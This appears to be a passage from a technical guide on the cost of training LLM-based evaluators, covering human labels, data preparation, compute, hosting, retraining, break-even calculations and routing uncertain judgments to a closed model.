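Outsiders can no longer find out how good a leading closed model would become if it were trained on their own human judgments. The owners can still run that experiment, but FLAMe doesn't settle the question because Google built it on a 24-billion-parameter model, not its strongest one. Vu and colleagues did not report how much training on the same human judgments would have improved Gemini 1.5 Pro, which already did slightly better than FLAMe on RewardBench with only a prompt.

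## What labels, training and retraining cost

A team that trains an evaluator pays for human labels, data preparation, computing, a new check against human judgments, and hosting. Hosting costs continue as long as the team uses the evaluator, and some or all of the other costs recur each time the team retrains it. For a small evaluator, labels usually cost far more than computing.

### Human labels

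The votes in Zheng and colleagues' study cost about $0.40 each, but most of the labelers were graduate students. A doctor or lawyer would charge much more to grade answers in their own field.

Every judge, whether prompted, corrected or trained, needs some human labels for checking, so only the labels beyond those are a cost of training. Sahoo and colleagues note that teams that use a judge typically have a small number of human scores for this purpose. If a judge agrees with people on about 80% of items, 400 labels measure that agreement with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points. Fitting a correction takes another 100 to 200 labels. Training an evaluator may take thousands more, and the team has to keep them separate from the 400, because an evaluator can do better on items it saw in training than on new ones.

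How many labels training needs depends on the task. Sahoo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 2 on 1% to 100% of four datasets and compared them with regressions on the judges' explanations. On pairs in which one response had a deliberate flaw, fine-tuning overtook the regression after about 680 training pairs. When the task was to match the exact human grade, the Llama regression was ahead up to about 1,700 grades of summaries and 4,100 of chatbot responses. With Prometheus 2, which had already been trained as a judge, fine-tuning matched more grades than the regression did.

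A team can check whether more labels are worth collecting by training on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels and testing each version on the same held-out items. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 adds less than a point, more labels of the same kind probably won't help much.

Corrections stop improving much sooner as labels are added. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, ten times as much data reduced the error of corrections fitted in one go by only 4.3%. A simple correction has few parameters to fit, so a team using one has little reason to buy thousands of labels.

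Developers can avoid paying for labels by using public datasets, as Vu and colleagues did for all 5.3 million judgments used to train FLAMe. But those judgments follow the rubrics of the researchers who collected them, so a company with its own standard for a good answer may still have to pay graders to apply it.

### Data preparation

Labels that are free still take work to prepare. Vu and colleagues spent three to four hours on each dataset. They read the original research, asked its authors about anything unclear, and found the human judgments in the downloaded files. Then they wrote instructions for the model, based on those given to the human graders where these existed, and converted everything to a common format. FLAMe's 102 tasks came from at most 102 datasets, so this took no more than about 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person.

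Xu and colleagues drew on 24 sources for FARE and wrote a rubric by hand for each existing dataset they used. At the same pace of three to four hours per source, 24 sources would take 72 to 96 hours, not including the time to generate new examples.

A team that trains on its own labels has only one dataset to convert, but it must write the grading guidelines, train the graders and remove duplicates.

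### Computing

The amount of computing used for training varies widely. FLAMe was trained on Google's TPUs, processors designed for machine learning, while Sahoo and colleagues used a single Nvidia A100.

| Evaluator | Training examples | Hardware | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMe | about 960,000 | 256 TPU chips | 30,000 steps |
| FLAMe-Opt-RM, with a reweighted mix of tasks | about 40,000 | 128 TPU chips | 5,000 steps |
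| FLAMe-RM, starting from the finished FLAMe | about 400 | 128 TPU chips | 50 steps |
| Sahoo and colleagues' judges, 7B and 8B | 680 to 8,390 | one A100 | 14 minutes to 4.6 hours |

The reweighted version used about 25 times fewer examples than FLAMe and scored a point higher on RewardBench. That count excludes the search for the right mix. Vu and colleagues trained copies of a partly trained model, each on a single task, for up to 3,000 steps. They rated each task's effect on every category of the benchmark, from −1 for harmful to +2 for helpful, and gave the helpful tasks more weight. With 102 tasks, the search could take 306,000 steps, ten times as many as FLAMe's training. They point out that a team needs only one search per application and can run it on a smaller model. Even so, the reweighted mix saves computing only if the team uses it repeatedly or greatly reduces the computing needed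 for the search.

Adapting a finished evaluator can take very little computing, as FLAMe-RM shows, though a new domain would probably need more than 50 steps.

Training a small evaluator is cheap, even from the start. Sahoo and colleagues' runs took 0.8 to 2 seconds of processor time per example. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, the longest run would cost about $9. Human labels for that run's 8,390 pairs would cost $8,390 at a dollar each.

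LoRA reduces the memory needed for training, so a team can use a cheaper processor or a larger base model, but it doesn't reduce the cost of labels. It suits small adaptations such as the one by Qian and colleagues, which used at most 500 labels per benchmark. At a dollar each, those labels would cost at most $500 per benchmark.

More elaborate methods need more computing. In FARE's training, the model writes four judgments of every sample, or about ten million in total. At the speeds Sahoo and colleagues measured for their judges, this would take roughly 400 hours on one A100, before any training on the results. Switching between writing judgments and training also slowed Xu and colleagues down, so for the larger model they used batches of 250,000 samples instead of 50,000 to switch less often.

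Each added stage of training also needs its own data. When Yang and colleagues left supervised fine-tuning out of FairJudge's training, agreement with people on PandaLM's test fell by 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points when they left out DPO. A team on a tight budget might reasonably skip DPO, although in FairJudge this stage also serves to reduce biases that may not show up in an agreement score.

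### Hosting

Yang and colleagues timed FairJudge on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The 8B version made 1,000 judgments in 16 minutes 52 seconds when it wrote out its reasons, and in 1 minute 19 seconds when it gave only verdicts. They report that leaving out the reasons reduced performance only marginally. The 2B version was about four times as fast as the 8B version, but its agreement with people on PandaLM's test was about five points lower.

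If such a card rents for $0.50 an hour, a judgment with reasons costs about $0.00014, assuming the card is always busy and makes about 85,000 judgments a day. A team that keeps the card running all day for 1,000 judgments pays $12, or $0.012 per judgment, which may be more than a closed model charges. Unless users are waiting for the results, the team can avoid this by collecting judgments into batches and renting the card only to process them.

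### What makes a team retrain

According to *Quantiles, Not Points*, a fine-tuned judge must be retrained whenever the rubric, the domain or the base model changes. A new generation of models to grade can also require retraining. Some of these changes cost less than others because they leave the old labels usable.

| What changes | What the team can keep | What it has to pay for again |
|---|---|---|
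| The rubric | Prompts and responses | Human grades, training, a fresh check |
| The domain | The old evaluator, as a starting point | Prompts, responses, human grades, training, a fresh check |
| The base model | All the data, including the labels | Training, a fresh check |
| The models being graded | Prompts and the rubric | Responses, human grades, training, a fresh check |

Changing the rubric is expensive because the existing labels follow the old one. An evaluator that takes the rubric as input, as FairJudge does, may be able to follow a new one without retraining, but the team still needs a few hundred new labels to check.

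A new domain can be cheaper if the evaluator already has broad training, as FARE's adaptation to code with 15,000 pairs suggests.

A team that changes its base model can reuse all its labels, but its old training method may not suit the new model. Xu and colleagues considered the finished Qwen3-8B too heavily trained to fine-tune well, so they started from its less trained base version and first trained it to judge using another model's output. After this step, it scored 48.3% on JudgeBench, four points below the finished Qwen3-8B, and the main training had to recover those points before it could produce any gain. A team that holds its own weights can postpone changing models, but a customer of a hosted service can't when the owner retires the model, as OpenAI will do in January.

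New generators make old responses less useful as training data. Xu and colleagues took their existing data largely from datasets published in 2024 or later, because these contain the most recent responses and fresh labels. But retraining on newer responses gained only a few points in the shelf-life study, so a new generation of models doesn't always justify retraining. A check with 400 new labels costs $400 at a dollar each and would detect a large drop in agreement. It could easily miss a drop of two or three points, but a drop that small may not justify the cost of retraining.

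The alternatives also require repeated work, though less of it. Both need to be checked again, and a correction also needs new grades. Refitting a correction with a method like quantile matching takes less than ten milliseconds on a laptop.

### How many judgments it takes to break even

Training can save money if the evaluator is cheaper to run than the closed model it replaces. The number of judgments needed to recover the fixed cost is

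N = fixed cost / (API price per judgment − own price per judgment).

Suppose a team buys 5,000 extra labels at $1 each, spends 40 hours on preparation at $50 an hour, and rents an A100 for 60 hours at $2 an hour. The fixed cost is $5,000 + $2,000 + $120, or $7,120. Sixty hours is enough for about 20 training runs at the slowest speed in Sahoo and colleagues' experiments, which leaves plenty of room for failed attempts. The total excludes the 400 labels for checking because a prompted judge would need them too.

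Suppose the closed model charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output. A judgment with 2,500 tokens of input and 500 of output then costs $0.010. If the team's own evaluator costs $0.001 per judgment,

N = 7,120 / (0.010 − 0.001) ≈ 791,000.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Fixed cost | API price | Own price | Judgments to break even |
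|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7,120 | $0.010 | $0.001 | 791,000 |
| The closed model writes 2,000 tokens per judgment | $7,120 | $0.025 | $0.001 | 297,000 |
| A closed model at a fifth of the price is good enough | $7,120 | $0.002 | $0.001 | 7,120,000 |
| Experts supply the labels at $10 each | $52,120 | $0.010 | $0.001 | 5,791,000 |
| 500 extra labels are enough | $2,620 | $0.010 | $0.001 | 291,000 |

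If the team retrains the evaluator twice a year and repeats all the work each time, it needs 791,000 judgments every six months, or about 4,300 a day, to break even. At 100,000 judgments a month, the evaluator would save $900 a month and take almost eight months to break even, so the next retraining would come due before then. If the team could reuse half the labels, each retraining would cost $4,620, and breaking even would take about 513,000 judgments every six months.

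A developer who tests a new version of a chatbot on 1,000 prompts every week needs only 26,000 judgments in six months, which is far too few. But if the evaluator supplies the reward for training another model that makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 prompts, one run takes 800,000 judgments. Choosing among several candidate answers for every user of a popular product can also quickly require that many.

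### When a cheaper judge is available

The calculation assumes that the alternative is a closed model. A prompted open-weight model of the same size costs as much to host as the trained evaluator, so if one is good enough, savings on running costs will never cover the cost of training. A correction can make the prompted model more attractive, as it did for gpt-oss-20B. But in *Quantiles, Not Points*, calibration worked less well for smaller models. It closed only 35% of the gap in error between Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5 and widened the gap for Qwen3.5-2B, although that model often gave answers the team's program couldn't process.

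Training can still pay if it prevents costly mistakes. Let d be the reduction in the error rate compared with the alternative, and c the cost of one error. Then

N = fixed cost / (alternative's price − own price + d × c).

Suppose the trained evaluator makes five fewer errors per 100 judgments than a prompted model that costs the same to run. If each error costs $2, because a person has to find and correct it, the team saves $0.10 per judgment and recovers the $7,120 after about 71,000 judgments. If each error costs $0.01, the team needs more than 14 million judgments to recover it.

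Extra errors can also cancel the saving from a lower running cost. If the trained evaluator makes two more errors per 100 judgments than the closed model in the first example, and each error costs $0.50, the extra errors add $0.010 per judgment. This is more than the $0.009 saved on running costs, so training would never recover its cost.

On cost alone, training an evaluator makes sense for a team with a stable rubric and a very large number of judgments to make, if the trained evaluator is about as accurate as the expensive model it replaces. If the team has free labels that fit the task, training is worthwhile at a much lower volume. It's a poor choice for occasional tests, for a rubric that changes every few months, or when a cheap prompted judge is accurate enough. A team that can't send its data to another company only needs to compare training with other models it can run itself.

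### Sending only the uncertain cases to a closed model

A team can use more than one judge. In CascadedEval, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, a fine-tuned judge grades every item, and GPT-4 regrades the half on which that judge was least confident.

To measure confidence, they used entropy, which is low when the judge puts most of its probability on a few tokens and high when it spreads the probability widely:

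H = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v).

T is the number of tokens in the judgment, and pₜ(v) is the probability the judge gives to token v at position t. For a one-token verdict with probabilities of 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B, H is 0.20. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, H is 0.67, so the second item would go to GPT-4 first.

Some text is easy for any language model to predict, so low entropy in the judge doesn't always mean that its training covered the item. Huang and colleagues therefore subtracted the base model's entropy on the same text from the judge's. If the judge's entropy is 0.20 and the base model's is 0.60, the difference of −0.40 suggests that training made the judge more certain. If both are 0.20, the difference is zero.

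The table gives average accuracy on the JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J test sets and on a set of pairs about safety. The column for a random half is the midpoint between the judge's accuracy and GPT-4's, which is what random selection would give on average.

| Fine-tuned judge | Alone | Random half to GPT-4 | Least confident half to GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 69.7% | 74.3% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
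| Auto-J-13B | 69.1% | 74.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |

Huang and colleagues describe this as accuracy on par with GPT-4 at half the API cost. On average, the combinations scored 1.4 and 1.7 points below GPT-4, but about three points above random selection. Results varied by test. With Auto-J, the combination slightly beat GPT-4 on PandaLM's and Auto-J's own test sets but scored 93.9% on the safety pairs, compared with GPT-4's 98.8%.

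Subtracting the base model's entropy made little difference. On the half of the examples where JudgeLM was most confident, its average accuracy was 79.1% with the subtraction and 79.6% without it. For Auto-J, the figures were 74.0% and 73.6%. A team could probably skip this step and avoid running a second model.

The team still pays to run its own judge on every item, in addition to half the API expense. At the first example's prices, a judgment costs $0.001 + 0.5 × $0.010, or $0.006 on average. This saves $0.004 per judgment instead of $0.009, so the team needs 1.78 million judgments to recover the $7,120. The saving is even smaller if the uncertain items tend to be long. In return, the team gets much more accurate judgments than its own judge could provide, which may be worth more than the lost saving.

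A team could try the same division of work without paying for training by using a prompted open-weight model as the first judge, since it also gives token probabilities. Huang and colleagues tested this approach only with fine-tuned judges, and a prompted model's confidence might be a less reliable guide to its mistakes.

They also suggest sending the judge's least confident items to people and training the judge on such items, but they left both ideas for later work. If this worked, a team could buy fewer labels for the next retraining by choosing the items its evaluator is least confident about. The team would still need a random sample for the fresh check, because measuring agreement only on the hardest items would make the evaluator look worse than it is.
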